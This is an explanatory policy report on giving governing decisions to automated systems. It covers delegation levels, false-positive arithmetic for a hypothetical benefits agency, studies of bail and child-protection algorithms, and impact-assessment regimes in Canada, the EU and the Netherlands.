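# Giving governing power to machines: how to find the intended and unintended effects before deployment

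## What it means to give a machine governing power

Governing power is the power to make decisions that bind other people, such as stopping a pension, setting a fine, awarding a contract, writing a rule or ordering an arrest. Tax and welfare offices have given parts of this power to software for decades, mostly where the rules were simple and there were many cases. Researchers at Stanford University found that 45% of the US federal agencies they studied had experimented with AI and related tools by 2020. Some governments now want to go further and let AI systems draft laws or run services, and Albania has given one the title of minister.

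In this report, an automated decision system is software that makes official decisions about people, or that produces a score, ranking or draft that an official uses to decide. Delegation means giving such a system the power to make or shape decisions, whether openly by statute or gradually through an office's daily practice. An institution considering delegation wants to know the effects beforehand, including the unwanted ones. Those effects depend a good deal on how much power the system actually gains.

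### A ladder of delegation

A system has the least governing power when it only informs people. In January 2026 Estonia discovered that a clerical error in its Gambling Tax Act had exempted online casinos from tax for the year. Luukas Kristjan Ilves, a former senior official, responded by building a "Mistake Finder". It collects every bill under discussion in the Riigikogu, the Estonian parliament, and flags broken cross-references, faulty sums and impossible dates (ERR News, *Estonian prime minister recommends parliament use AI to check bills*). Members of parliament can ignore what it flags and risk only embarrassment.

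At the next level up, a system ranks or selects cases. ATLAS, a program of the US Department of Homeland Security, scanned more than 16.5 million records of naturalised Americans and flagged about 124,000 for officers to review for possible loss of citizenship. Officers still make the decisions, but the software selects the people they decide about.

At the next level up, a system decides and the person affected can appeal. Estonia already handles child benefits this way. Software checks the child's age and place of residence and grants the money without any official taking part. At the level above that, the system's decision is final and no human hears complaints. An app that used an algorithm to shut a driver out of work, with no appeal to a human, would be at this level. Estonian legislators have forbidden this. ERR News' *Platform Work Act passes, boosting rights for Bolt, Wolt drivers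 and couriers* describes a law under which a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account.

A system that writes rules has a wider reach than one that applies them, because each rule settles a whole class of cases in advance. Examples at this level mostly involve drafting. Liisa Pakosta, Estonia's justice minister, has urged members of parliament to use AI tools to help draft and review bills. Allar Jõks, a former Chancellor of Justice, thought such support might not be a bad idea, but wondered what purpose a parliament of 101 members would serve if AI began to replace them. At the highest level, a system commands force. In automatic mode, the US Navy's Phalanx gun detects an incoming missile and fires at it without waiting for a sailor. Phalanx barely governs anyone because its purpose is to stop missiles, but a police or military system that selected people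 as targets would belong at the same level.

The ladder ranks systems by the power they hold, which is a poor guide to the damage they can do. A program whose decisions on library fines are final ranks above ATLAS but can do much less damage.

Estonia also shows how hard it can be to say which rung a system occupies, or should occupy. The country automated benefits and tax refunds without any provision that expressly allowed it; officials inferred permission from the law. In December 2025 the Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs proposed to settle the legal question and to extend automation to simple discretionary decisions, where several outcomes are lawful. According to ERR News' *Estonia mulling automating late fees and other penalties*, an algorithm might set a late fee based on the length of the delay and whether the person had been late before. The person would get notice and have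 about 10 to 14 days to object. An objection would pause the process and bring in an official, and a human would handle every later appeal. The ministry saw the greatest risk in wrong data rather than in the technology, and left it to individuals to keep their records current and to intervene when the machine makes a mistake.

The bill that reached parliament was more cautious. Minutes of the constitutional committee of the Riigikogu (2026) for 4 June record a vote of six to none, with one abstention, for a clause that allows automated discretionary decisions only where a special law provides for them. The committee rejected, by six to one, a proposal from the Isamaa party to ban such decisions outright, and proposed a final vote for 17 June 2026. Under the committee's text, the library fine would first need its own statute. But the committee also dropped a parallel restriction, which the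 ministry considered too tight, on decisions that depend on undefined legal concepts. That looks like a gap, because deciding whether somebody had a "good reason" for missing a deadline also takes judgment, even if lawyers do not class it as discretion.

### Who really decides

The discussion so far concerns what the law permits, which can differ from what happens in an office. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) define formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. Their examples involve people, such as shareholders who formally control a board and top executives who rubber-stamp whatever the divisions propose.

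The model behind the terms has a principal, who holds the right to choose among projects, and an agent, who looks for good ones on her behalf. The principal finds out what each project is worth with probability *E*, and the agent does with probability *e*. Each can raise that probability by making more effort. An informed principal picks her own favourite. If only the agent is informed, the principal accepts the agent's proposal, because a blind choice would probably turn out worse. So the agent holds real authority in a share (1 − *E*) × *e* of cases, even though the principal could overrule every one. If software takes the agent's place and produces a recommendation for every file, and the official has time to study only one file in ten, the software settles 90% of the files.

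The principal also chooses how hard to look, and this is where the model becomes uncomfortable. Write *B* for the value to her of her best project, and α for the fraction of that value which the agent's favourite brings her on average. Her expected payoff, before the cost of her own effort, is

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*.

A little more checking therefore gains her (1 − *e*α)*B* per unit of *E*. This gain shrinks as the agent has an answer more often (higher *e*) and as its answers usually suit her better (higher α). On this account, officials have less reason to supervise a good system, and one who stops reading the files is behaving sensibly.

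Aghion and Tirole list conditions that give subordinates more real authority. A superior with many subordinates has less attention for each. She gives urgent decisions only a cursory investigation, and if a subordinate's proposals are close enough to what she wants, she approves them without checking. Sharing responsibility among several superiors can also increase subordinates' real authority, because each superior leaves the checking to the others, though the effect reverses under some assumptions about how much effort checking takes.

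The theory's main argument for delegation is that an agent shows more initiative when nobody overrules it. This does not apply to software, which does not work harder because people trust it. In the model, the gap between α and 1 exists because the agent has its own interests. With software, the gap comes from the people who chose what it should predict and how suspicious a case must look before the software flags it. Some of the real authority that an official loses goes to these people, who may work for a supplier.

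Under Estonia's platform law, a human must make the decision to close an account, but the law also expects automated systems to support or trigger restrictions. When one does, the law gives workers a written explanation and a review within 14 days. Formal authority therefore rests with a person, but whether she has real authority depends on how many closures she has to approve each day.

### A benefits agency and its arithmetic

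A hypothetical agency pays benefits to 1,000,000 people and is considering a system that would suspend payments it flags as fraudulent. In this example, 1% of recipients are committing fraud. This is the base rate, the share of all cases that have the property the system looks for. The system catches 80% of the fraud and wrongly flags 5% of honest recipients. Each honest recipient it flags is a false positive, a case that the system flags although it lacks the property.

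| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Honest | 49,500 | 940,500 | 990,000 |
| Total | 57,500 | 942,500 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 57,500 flags, 8,000 (about 14%) are correct. The same system classifies almost 95% of all recipients correctly, a figure its supplier could truthfully advertise. The two percentages differ because honest people outnumber fraudsters by 99 to 1, so wrongly flagging a small share of honest people produces more flags than catching most of the fraudsters.

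In general, if *p* is the base rate, *r* the share of fraud caught and *f* the share of honest people flagged, the share of flags that are correct is

*pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

If the fraud rate were 10% instead of 1%, about 64% of flags would be right. If fraud stayed at 1% but the agency cut the false positive rate from 5% to 1% without catching any less fraud, about 45% would be right. If the original software were tested on old cases, half of them fraudulent and half honest, about 94% of its flags would be right. An agency can learn very little about its own recipients from that 94% unless it also knows the mix of cases in the test.

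The agency could keep a human in charge and let the system only recommend suspension. Officials would then have to read 57,500 files, which at an hour each is roughly a year's work for 35 people. If the agency assigns five, each file gets less than nine minutes. Aghion and Tirole would expect officials this overloaded to approve what they are given, so in practice the system would be suspending payments, even though its formal role was only to recommend.

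A fair comparison has to count officials' mistakes too. Suppose a hundred officials worked through the same million people and also wrongly suspended 5% of the honest ones. Just as many people would be wrongly suspended, but the errors would vary from one official to another. One might be harsh on missing papers, while another might judge poorly on a bad day. A second official would therefore have a good chance of correcting the first one's mistake. If their judgments were independent, both would wrongly suspend only one honest person in 400. Their judgments are never fully independent, because officials share guidance, training and often prejudices, but they are far from identical.

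A single rule gives the same answer to the same data every time, so asking again repeats any error. The errors also tend to fall on the same sort of people, such as seasonal workers whose uneven income resembles concealment, and they can all arrive on one night. An appeals office that copes with a steady trickle of complaints about a hundred officials would receive tens of thousands at once, and people's rent would fall due while they waited. Australia's Robodebt scheme followed this pattern when it raised false debts against welfare recipients by averaging their incomes with one formula. Uniformity also makes errors easier to fix, provided somebody notices them. An engineer can correct a wrong threshold in one place for everybody in an afternoon, while correcting a hundred officials would take longer.

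### Effects that people intend, foresee or miss

The 8,000 correct flags are the intended effect of the agency's system. The 49,500 false ones are unintended but foreseeable, since anyone can calculate them from the three percentages before launch. Other effects may be unforeseen. For example, people entitled to a benefit might stop claiming it because a neighbour lost hers for two months. It helps to keep these three kinds of effect separate, because "unintended" is easily mistaken for "unforeseeable". An agency that launches with the table above in its files has accepted the false positives, even if it later says otherwise.

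*The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, a 1936 paper by the American sociologist Robert K. Merton, gives the classic explanation of why people fail to foresee the effects of their actions. Merton named five causes. The simplest is ignorance: the agency may not know how many recipients share an address or a bank account for innocent reasons. The second is error, or faulty reasoning, especially assuming that what worked before will work again, as when a model learns from the frauds of ten years ago. The third is an immediate interest so pressing that people do not look beyond it. A ministry that must show savings in this year's budget will not spend long considering next year's appeals. Basic values can have the same effect. Someone who thinks that fraud must be punished as a matter of principle may see no need to consider the consequences.

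The last cause is the self-defeating prediction. A public forecast can change people's behaviour in ways that stop it from coming true. Merton's example was Marx's forecast of growing misery among workers, which encouraged the labour organisation that helped to prevent it. The agency could face this problem on a smaller scale. Once word spreads that the system looks for several claims from one address, organised fraudsters will rent more addresses, while large families will stay where they are and continue to be flagged.

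These causes call for different remedies. More research reduces ignorance and error, but only up to a point, because nobody can study everything before acting. It helps much less with interest and values, where the knowledge is often available but the people in charge have reasons not to want it. Impact assessment, a structured inquiry before deployment into whom a system will affect and how, has to address both kinds of cause, and a procedure that finds the facts may not get anyone to pay attention to them.

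### Where the disagreement lies

There are four competing views of what the agency should do. The first is that human officials are slow, inconsistent and sometimes unfair, so a system that does better overall should get the job. The second is that the agency may delegate if it first finds out whom the system will affect, tests it, and is prepared to drop it. The third is that some powers should stay with people however well a machine performs, because a person who loses her income is owed a decision by someone who can answer for it. The fourth is less about any single agency than about the risk of gradual disempowerment, in which many separate handovers, each reasonable enough, leave people with little influence over their own institutions.

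Much of this disagreement is about facts. The case for assessing a system first looks strong if the harms of past systems were visible before launch and if tests predict what a system does in use. It looks much weaker if institutions ignore their assessors. The agency's plan to have an official confirm each suspension depends on whether human reviewers catch a machine's errors. Nearly everyone's willingness to accept the risk depends on whether the agency could take the power back, and on what would have happened by then to the people it had cut off.

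## The case for handing decisions over to machines

People who favour delegation compare machines with the officials they would replace. A system that makes mistakes may still be an improvement if those officials make more of them or take a year to reach a decision. *Algorithm v. Algorithm* (Coglianese and Lai, 2022) argues that government already runs on algorithms, if the word covers any series of steps that leads to a result. These include the steps in an official's thinking and the procedures of courts, legislatures and agencies. Critics call software complex, inscrutable and prone to bias, but nobody can directly inspect a caseworker's reasons for refusing a claim either.

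In a companion chapter, *Assessing Automated Administration*, Coglianese and Lai (2022) review the failings of human decision-makers. Tired people lose track of information, and most people favour evidence for what they already believe. Working in groups does not reliably help, because members suppress their doubts or leave the effort to others. They also cite the Bay of Pigs and the Challenger space shuttle explosion, though they do not claim that AI would have prevented either. These disasters are weak evidence about whether software would handle routine claims better. Coglianese and Lai also cite more relevant findings that American judges' sentences vary with the defendant's race and that decisions on disability benefits differ markedly between officials, so a disabled person's income can depend on who handles the claim.

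Another reason to prefer software is that it can't be bribed. Coglianese and Lai argue that an algorithm follows whatever objective its operators set, so it can serve the public more faithfully than an official with her own interests, provided the operators act responsibly and under public oversight. The people who choose the threshold and enter the data could still be bribed, and because there would be fewer people worth bribing, each would be worth a larger bribe.

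On this view, deciding not to deploy a system also harms people. *Digital Versus Human Algorithms* (Coglianese and Lai, The Regulatory Review, 2022) cites the US tax authority's estimate in early 2022 that it still had as many as 35 million returns from the previous year to process. The delay hurts a family waiting for a refund even if the eventual decision is perfect. The harm is worse in child protection. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) calculates that most California children whose maltreatment investigators first confirmed between 2014 and 2019 had appeared in an earlier report that nobody investigated. Such harms rarely cause a scandal, because they are spread over thousands of separate decisions and no single program is to blame. But they are a reason to automate only if the software would have done better, and that has to be measured.

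### The bail study

The best-known measurement concerns bail. After an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and the choice depends heavily on a forecast of what the defendant would do if released. Coglianese and Lai rely on a study by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), who used records of more than 750,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. State law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to return to court. The researchers therefore used missed court dates as their main outcome, which they call "crime" for short.

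Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model on defendants whom judges had released. The model combined many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the ones before it. It used a defendant's current charge, criminal record and age to estimate the probability that he would miss a court date. The researchers then applied it to defendants outside the training data, ranked them by predicted risk and simulated releasing them in order, starting with the lowest risk.

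The simulation had two versions. The first stopped releasing people once the share in jail equalled the share that judges had jailed, and "crime" fell by up to 24.7%. The second went on releasing people until "crime" reached the judges' level, and the jailing rate was up to 41.9% lower. Holding one quantity fixed is clever because it avoids having to decide how many missed court dates are worth a month of somebody's liberty. A model that does better on one measure and no worse on the other is an improvement however the two are weighed.

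Part of the gain came from the 1% of defendants whom the model ranked as riskiest. Judges released nearly half of them, and more than half of those released then missed a court date.

### Outcomes that nobody observed

Both simulations are limited by the records, which show whether a released defendant came back to court but not what a jailed defendant would have done. This is called the selective-labels problem, because past decisions determine which cases have a recorded outcome, or label. A judge may have jailed a man because of something she saw in court that wasn't in the file. If so, he was a worse risk than released men with the same record, and a model that treats them alike will underestimate the risk of releasing him.

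Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with this by using the fact that some judges are stricter than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. The courts assign cases more or less by chance, so the two judges see similar people. The researchers take the lenient judge's 90, all of whom have outcomes on record, and let the model choose ten more to jail. They then compare the remaining 80 with the strict judge's 80, without guessing any outcomes. In such comparisons, the model chose better than the stricter judges.

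The method can show what would happen if a model's predictions were used to jail people whom a lenient judge released, but not if they were used to release people whom even lenient judges jailed. The 41.9% figure depends on the second case, so it rests on the assumption that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records. The researchers checked how much the gains shrank if the jailed defendants were riskier than their records suggested. The result is good evidence that judges rank risks poorly, but weaker evidence about how many people New York could safely have released. No court had yet used the model.

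A later study, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, looked at judges who saw an algorithm's recommendation and could override it. When they did, 90% of them performed worse than the algorithm, and most did no better than chance. A supporter of delegation will ask why judges should keep the final say. The other 10% weaken that argument, because they improved on the algorithm, and taking discretion away from every judge would lose what they add.

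Some algorithms are only slightly more accurate than people. In an experiment by Dressel and Farid, 400 people recruited online read short descriptions of real defendants and guessed who would offend again within two years. They were right 62% of the time, while COMPAS, a risk tool widely used in American courts, was right 65% of the time. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* reports a replication that gave nearly the same result under similar conditions. Algorithms did better than people on other datasets, particularly when participants weren't told after each guess whether they had been right. Working officials seldom get such prompt feedback, so the results without it probably describe their position better. Even so, greater accuracy alone is a weak argument for a tool that beats untrained people by only three percentage points.

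### A trial in child protection

Grimon and Mills ran a randomised trial in a large Colorado county to test what happens when officials use a system on real families, which simulations on old records can't show. In the county, teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to discuss reports of possible abuse or neglect. A team has minutes to decide whether to send an investigator, and it sends one in about 30% of cases.

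The tool gave each child a score from 1 to 20, based on the probability that the authorities would remove the child to foster care within two years. A score of 1 meant a probability below 0.5%, and 20 meant 48%. The developers had trained it on about 500,000 past cases, using mainly the family's history with the service and leaving out race and ethnicity. Given a random child who was later removed and a random child who was not, the tool would score the first higher about 76% of the time. It had no access to the new allegation, which the workers could read for themselves. The developers meant the score to add to the workers' judgment.

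For 17 months from November 2020, a trial randomly assigned which households' scores the teams could see. It covered 4,681 children, and a family that came back kept its original assignment. Workers did not have to consult the score, but they recorded it in their notes in at least 73% of the cases where it was available. Grimon and Mills followed the children through statewide hospital records. Using hospital records avoids much of the problem in the bail study, because a hospital records a broken arm whether or not the team sent an investigator.

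Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury (about 132 per thousand children, compared with 166). The evidence is suggestive (*p* = 0.068; chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time). An index combining injuries with five other kinds of hospital visit was 0.05 standard deviations lower (*p* = 0.046). Grimon and Mills had named the six components in advance but not how to combine them, which could justify discounting the index result a little. The trial found no clear difference in repeat reports or removals to foster care.

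Two other results make it more believable that the effect is real. When the tool was temporarily unavailable for some families in the group with scores, workers saw no scores for them, and their children fared about as well as those in the control group. Investigators, who did not routinely see the scores, found existing injuries more often among the children the teams sent them to see, an increase of five percentage points from a base of 6%.

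The evidence that the tool reduced disparities in harm is weak. Without the tool, Hispanic children, girls and children from low-income families suffered more harm than others. The estimates imply that the tool cut such gaps by roughly 50 to 80%, but none of these reductions is statistically distinguishable from zero. An earlier draft reported a highly significant joint result that came from a software error. The evidence about who got investigated is stronger. In the control group, teams investigated Black children with low scores far more often than other children with low scores, and the gap largely disappeared when teams could see the score. But the whole trial included only 170 Black children, so the size of this effect is very uncertain.

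The workers used the scores to choose better among children with similar scores. They carried out no more investigations than before and did not shift them towards children with high scores. Siblings, custody and changes over time came up more often in their meeting notes when a score was available, and the benefits were concentrated in complicated cases. The score seems to have reduced the work of piecing together a family's history, which left the team more time to think about the new report.

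This success supports giving officials a tool, which is much less than replacing them. Colorado law ruled out a trial arm in which the software decided alone, so Grimon and Mills simulated one in which investigators went to the 30% of children with the highest scores. Under assumptions that favoured the software, workers with the tool did slightly better on child harm than the software alone, but the difference was too small to be reliable. The software alone would also have sent investigators to significantly more Hispanic and low-income families than workers did without the tool. The simulation may understate how well full automation could work, because its decisions did not take account of the allegation, which a system built to decide alone would surely include.

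### Language models as judges

Both tools so far calculate a number from a table of facts. Large language models, which read and write ordinary text, could take on work that involves arguments, such as deciding an appeal. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to repeat an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. Each judge had decided a fictional appeal in a war crimes case. The materials varied in whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court's ruling agreed with precedent.

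The human judges responded to sympathy and hardly at all to precedent, while GPT-4o did the opposite. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make the model behave more like the judges, without success. A supporter of delegation could take the model's adherence to precedent as proof of integrity, since judges are formally supposed to follow precedent and ignore sympathy. A critic could say that experienced judges know when a rule would cause an injustice and that the model missed it. The experiment cannot settle this disagreement, because it measured what influences a decision and the case had no agreed right answer. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is several generations old, so the study is a poor guide to what current models would do.

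### What a measured outcome leaves out

The main objection to this argument is that a system can predict accurately and still fail to serve the decision's purpose. A bail judge may care more about a violent offence than about a missed court date, and may also care whether the jails fill up with people of one race. A model that predicts only missed court dates could do so more accurately than the judge while ignoring her other aims.

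To address this objection, Kleinberg and colleagues checked other outcomes. In their simulations, every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the gains were compatible with smaller racial disparities. The general reply is to measure how well a decision serves each of its purposes. Coglianese and Lai accept that a machine-learning system needs a mathematical objective, so someone must define "fairness" before the system can use it. They see this as an advantage, because an agency that has to write down how much accuracy it would give up for more equal results has made a choice that the public can read and dispute, whereas an official makes the same trade-off without stating it, and perhaps differently from day to day.

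The reply works for purposes that somebody has thought of and can measure, and the Colorado trial shows how easily a purpose can be overlooked. The tool predicted which children would be placed in foster care, but the workers had to decide which children a visit would help, and these can be different children. Of those with the highest possible score, 30% had already had an investigation in the previous year, so another one might have achieved little. Grimon and Mills avoided confusing the two questions because they judged the tool by injuries, not by how well it predicted foster care placements.

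A benefits agency faces the same risk. If it trains a system on past findings of fraud, the system learns what kind of person investigators used to catch, which may differ from who commits fraud. A wrongful suspension that lasts two days also counts the same in an accuracy figure as one that lasts four months and makes a family lose its home. The agency can fix the first problem by investigating some cases at random, and the second by counting days without income. No measurement will satisfy people who believe that a person is owed a decision by another human being, however good the machine is, but their objection is one of principle and does not affect the claim about results.

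### Better than what happens now

An agency that accepts this view has much to establish before launch. Coglianese and Lai set four preconditions: enough money and expertise, a precise goal, plenty of relevant data, and data that fit the people the system will be used to judge. An agency that meets them must still assess whether automation would improve on the status quo, considering the task itself, the people directly affected and society at large. The system need not be perfect, "just better than the status quo", but someone has to demonstrate that it is better.

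Even "better" needs a careful definition for the agency with 1,000,000 recipients, 10,000 of whom are fraudulent. Suppose its officials now catch 3,000 of the fraudsters and wrongly suspend 6,000 honest people.

| | Fraudsters caught | Honest people suspended | Recipients classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials now | 3,000 | 6,000 | 98.7% |
| The proposed system | 8,000 | 49,500 | 94.9% |
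| Nobody suspended | 0 | 0 | 99.0% |

The last row has the highest overall accuracy even though it amounts to giving up, so accuracy is the wrong measure. The system catches 5,000 more fraudsters than the officials do but suspends 43,500 more honest people, almost nine for each extra fraudster. Whether that is an improvement depends on how one weighs the two errors, which no test can determine. The agency could avoid this problem by following the bail study and raising the level of suspicion at which the system flags a case until it wrongly suspends 6,000 people, as the officials do. If it still caught more than the officials' 3,000 fraudsters, it would be better than they are.

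The agency probably lacks the facts it needs, because it knows about fraud only where its investigators looked, which is the selective-labels problem again. It would have to choose recipients at random and investigate each one thoroughly. At a fraud rate of 1%, a sample of 10,000 would contain about 100 fraudsters, enough for a rough comparison. One group of officials would judge the same files without seeing the system's output, and a second group would judge them with it, since the Colorado results suggest that officials and the system together could do better than either alone. Few offices would welcome this test, because it would give them their first reliable count of how many innocent people their own staff suspend.

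## The case for assessing first, and how impact assessments work

A test on randomly chosen cases would show the benefits agency whether its officials or the software make fewer mistakes. It would not settle what protection a family should have if its benefits are wrongly suspended, or who must agree before the system goes live. Many people who accept software making decisions want those matters settled first. They think an institution may delegate a power once it has examined the effects, provided that the safeguards are stronger when the stakes are higher. For a program that calculates library fines, a short form and a phone number for complaints may be enough. Before letting software stop anyone's income, the agency should consult outside experts, set up appeals and get a senior official's approval.

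The main reason to assess first is that a mistake is easier to correct before launch, when nobody has lost anything. Once the system has suspended 49,500 honest people, the agency has to find them, repay them and address any harm they suffered in the meantime. The safeguards have to vary between programs because assessment also takes time and work. If every small program needed months of expert review, officials would either give up useful automation or treat the review as a formality.

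### Where the idea comes from

Impact assessments are modelled on environmental law. The National Environmental Policy Act, which the US Congress passed in 1969, required a federal agency planning a major project, such as a dam, to write a detailed statement of the project's environmental effects. The statement had to cover unavoidable harm, alternatives to the project and any resources it would irreversibly commit. The agency that wanted the dam was responsible for the statement and could still build the dam afterwards. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the Supreme Court held that the Act forbids uninformed decisions rather than unwise ones. But opponents could sue over gaps in the statement, which gave agencies a reason to be thorough.

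Congress tried another arrangement in 1972, when it created the Office of Technology Assessment to advise its members. The office's staff studied whole technologies for congressional committees and had no project of their own to defend. They usually set out options and left the choice to the politicians. Congress stopped funding the office in 1995. By then, several European parliaments had set up similar bodies.

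Assessments of automated decision systems mostly follow the model of environmental impact assessments. The institution that wants the system describes the effects, one system at a time, and then usually decides for itself whether to go ahead.

### Canada's questionnaire

In Canada, a federal department that wants to automate a decision fills in an online questionnaire, and the resulting score determines which safeguards it must adopt under a government-wide directive. *AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024) lists the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police among the bodies that have used the questionnaire.

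According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive applies to any system that contributes to a decision about a client, even if an officer makes the final decision. This includes systems that estimate the probability of fraud or recommend that an officer refuse a benefit, so the benefits agency could not avoid the directive by keeping its officials formally in charge. Simple software is also covered if it replaces someone's judgment, but a program that only applies a plain statutory rule, such as a minimum age of 18, is not. The directive does not apply to some institutions, including the Canada Revenue Agency.

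A department answers the questionnaire at the start of design, when the answers can still shape the system, and again just before launch, to check that they match what the developers built. It publishes the second set of results and must review them on a schedule and whenever it changes what the system does.

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, as updated in May 2026, has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. The table gives the maximum score for each area, with invented scores for the benefits agency.

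| Area | Questions | Maximum | The agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Impact on people and the environment | 20 | 52 | 30 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 22 |
| Total | 65 | 169 | 90 |

The agency's 90 points are 53% of the maximum, which puts it at Level III out of four. The level determines the duties:

| Level | Score | Outside reviewers | Who makes the final decision | Who approves the launch |
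|---|---|---|---|---|
| I (little or no impact) | 0–25% | None | The system may | No special approval |
| II (moderate) | 26–50% | At least one | The system may | No special approval |
| III (high) | 51–75% | At least one | A human | The department's deputy head |
| IV (very high) | 76–100% | At least two | A human | The Treasury Board |

A deputy head is the top civil servant in a department, and the Treasury Board is a committee of ministers. The last two columns follow the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* reports that the directive was amended in June 2025 to strengthen testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior officials. The government's draft of the changes, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept the requirements for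 a human decision and high-level approval at Levels III and IV. At Levels I and II, it added approval by an assistant deputy minister and required that humans be able to override the system.

The smaller duties in the draft also increase with the level. Every department would have to tell clients that it uses an automated system and publish a general explanation of how it works. From Level II, the department would also have to explain its individual decision to anyone it refused a benefit, and analyse how the system might affect different groups. At Level III, staff would need recurring technical training on the system.

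### What two points can buy

A second set of 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, gives credit for safeguards. Up to 10 points come from consulting people, and the rest from measures to protect data quality, procedural fairness and privacy. If a department earns less than 80% of the 77 points, its raw risk score stands. If it earns 80% or more, 15% comes off. With *R* for the raw score and *M* for the mitigation score, the final score is

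*R* if *M*/77 < 0.8, and 0.85 × *R* otherwise.

If the agency earns 60 mitigation points, or 78%, it gets no deduction and stays at Level III. With 62 points it would pass 80%, which would lower its score to 76.5 points, or 45%, and move it to Level II.

Under the directive's 2023 text, those two points determine whether a person must make the final decision on each suspension. A manager who finds them could avoid hiring the about 35 officials the agency would otherwise need to read its flagged files.

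The designers had a reason to reward safeguards, because a department that has consulted claimants and built a good appeals process runs a less dangerous system, and without some reward it might put off both. The 15% deduction is also modest, and it moves a project from Level III to Level II only if the raw score is between about 86 and 100. But the safeguards that earn the points need not address the danger that put the project at Level III. A department could earn some of its points by removing names from its data, which does not help a woman whose benefit is stopped by mistake. Once the project is at Level II, the department is allowed to drop the official who might have noticed the mistake. The deduction would make more sense if a department had to earn it with safeguards against the harms that raised its score.

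Another problem with adding up the points is that a low score in one area can offset a high score in another. Data questions carry slightly more points than impact questions. A system with the worst possible scores for its impact and the kind of decision it makes, and no points anywhere else, would have 60 points, or 36%, and be placed at Level II. No real project would score zero on everything else, but a department with tidy data and a simple algorithm could come closer to this result than it should. A rule that places systems with the worst impact scores directly at Level III would prevent this.

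### When nobody knows the answer

In the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a department that does not know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This instruction was already in a 2024 version, when the questionnaire had only 51 questions on risk and 34 on mitigation.

This is strict for safeguards, since a department gets no credit for a measure it cannot confirm, but generous for risks, because the lowest score means the least danger. The impact questions cover how long a decision's effects last and how well the system works for people in different groups. An agency that tests its software on disabled recipients and finds that it flags them too often may therefore get a higher risk score than one that never tested for this. If the benefits agency scores 6 fewer points because it doesn't know some answers, its total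 falls from 90 to 84, slightly under 50%, and it drops to Level II even though its system is no safer.

The instruction to give unknown answers the lowest score makes some sense at the start of a project, when nobody knows much. If every unknown answer got the highest score, most new projects would begin at Level IV, and departments would be tempted to guess. The instruction is much harder to defend just before launch, because the department has had months to find out and anything it still doesn't know is a risk. The obvious fix is to allow the lowest score in the first assessment and require the highest in the second, before launch.

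Outside reviewers can catch some of these errors. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, they start by checking the department's answers against the evidence. If they find discrepancies, they should pause the review until the department has dealt with them. The guide suggests allowing one to three months for a review. If the reviewers report major issues, the department often has to make substantial changes before launch. The department publishes the review, or a plain-language summary if there are reasons to keep parts confidential.

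The reviewers have no veto. The department chooses them and may pay them, and an assistant deputy minister considers their report alongside the department's reply. But the guide requires reviewers to disclose conflicts of interest and recommends choosing them from outside the department.

Level I projects have no reviewer to catch an undeserved low score, though this is the level where such a score would do most to hide a problem. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that sorts work on benefit claims show how little Level I required under an older version of the rules. The system scored 30 points, and the department needed neither an outside review nor a notice to the people affected. The score may well have been right, but the only outsiders who could question it were members of the public who happened to find the form online.

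### Assessing rights without a score

By contrast, Article 27 of the European Union's AI Act requires some organisations to carry out a "fundamental rights impact assessment" before they first use a high-risk AI system. The requirement applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and banks and insurers that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to decide whether somebody should receive or keep a benefit, so the benefits agency would have to comply.

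The assessment must describe how the agency will use the system, for how long and how often, which groups of people it is likely to affect, and what specific harms they could suffer. It must also explain how humans will oversee the system and what the agency will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain. The agency reports the results to a national supervisory authority. Public bodies also enter a summary in an EU database, with exceptions for areas such as policing.

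The Article 27 assessment has no points, so an agency cannot improve its result by gaining a few, but a bad result also has no automatic consequences. In Canada, a human has to make the final decision at Level III. Under Article 27, an agency describes the oversight it has planned, and the supervisor does not have to approve the plan before launch. Other parts of the Act impose duties on high-risk systems, but they are much the same whether a system affects a thousand people or a million.

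EU legislators have also postponed this duty. Article 27 belongs to a set of rules for high-risk systems that were due to apply from August 2026. For stand-alone systems such as the agency's, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027. Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports the final vote on 29 June 2026. Morgan Lewis' *EU Approves Delays and Other Amendments to Certain EU AI Act Obligations* (2026) advises businesses to treat the change as extra time, since the obligations are largely the same. An agency could launch its system in the spring of 2027 without an Article 27 assessment, though EU data protection law would probably still require a separate one.

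The Netherlands had a method of this kind before the AI Act existed. Utrecht University developed the Impact Assessment for Human Rights in the Use of Algorithms, or IAMA, for the Dutch interior ministry in 2021. It is meant to help the people responsible for a system hold a structured discussion of why they want the algorithm, what data it will use and how staff will act on its output. In the original edition, they then answered questions about each right at stake, including whether a less intrusive measure could achieve the same aim.

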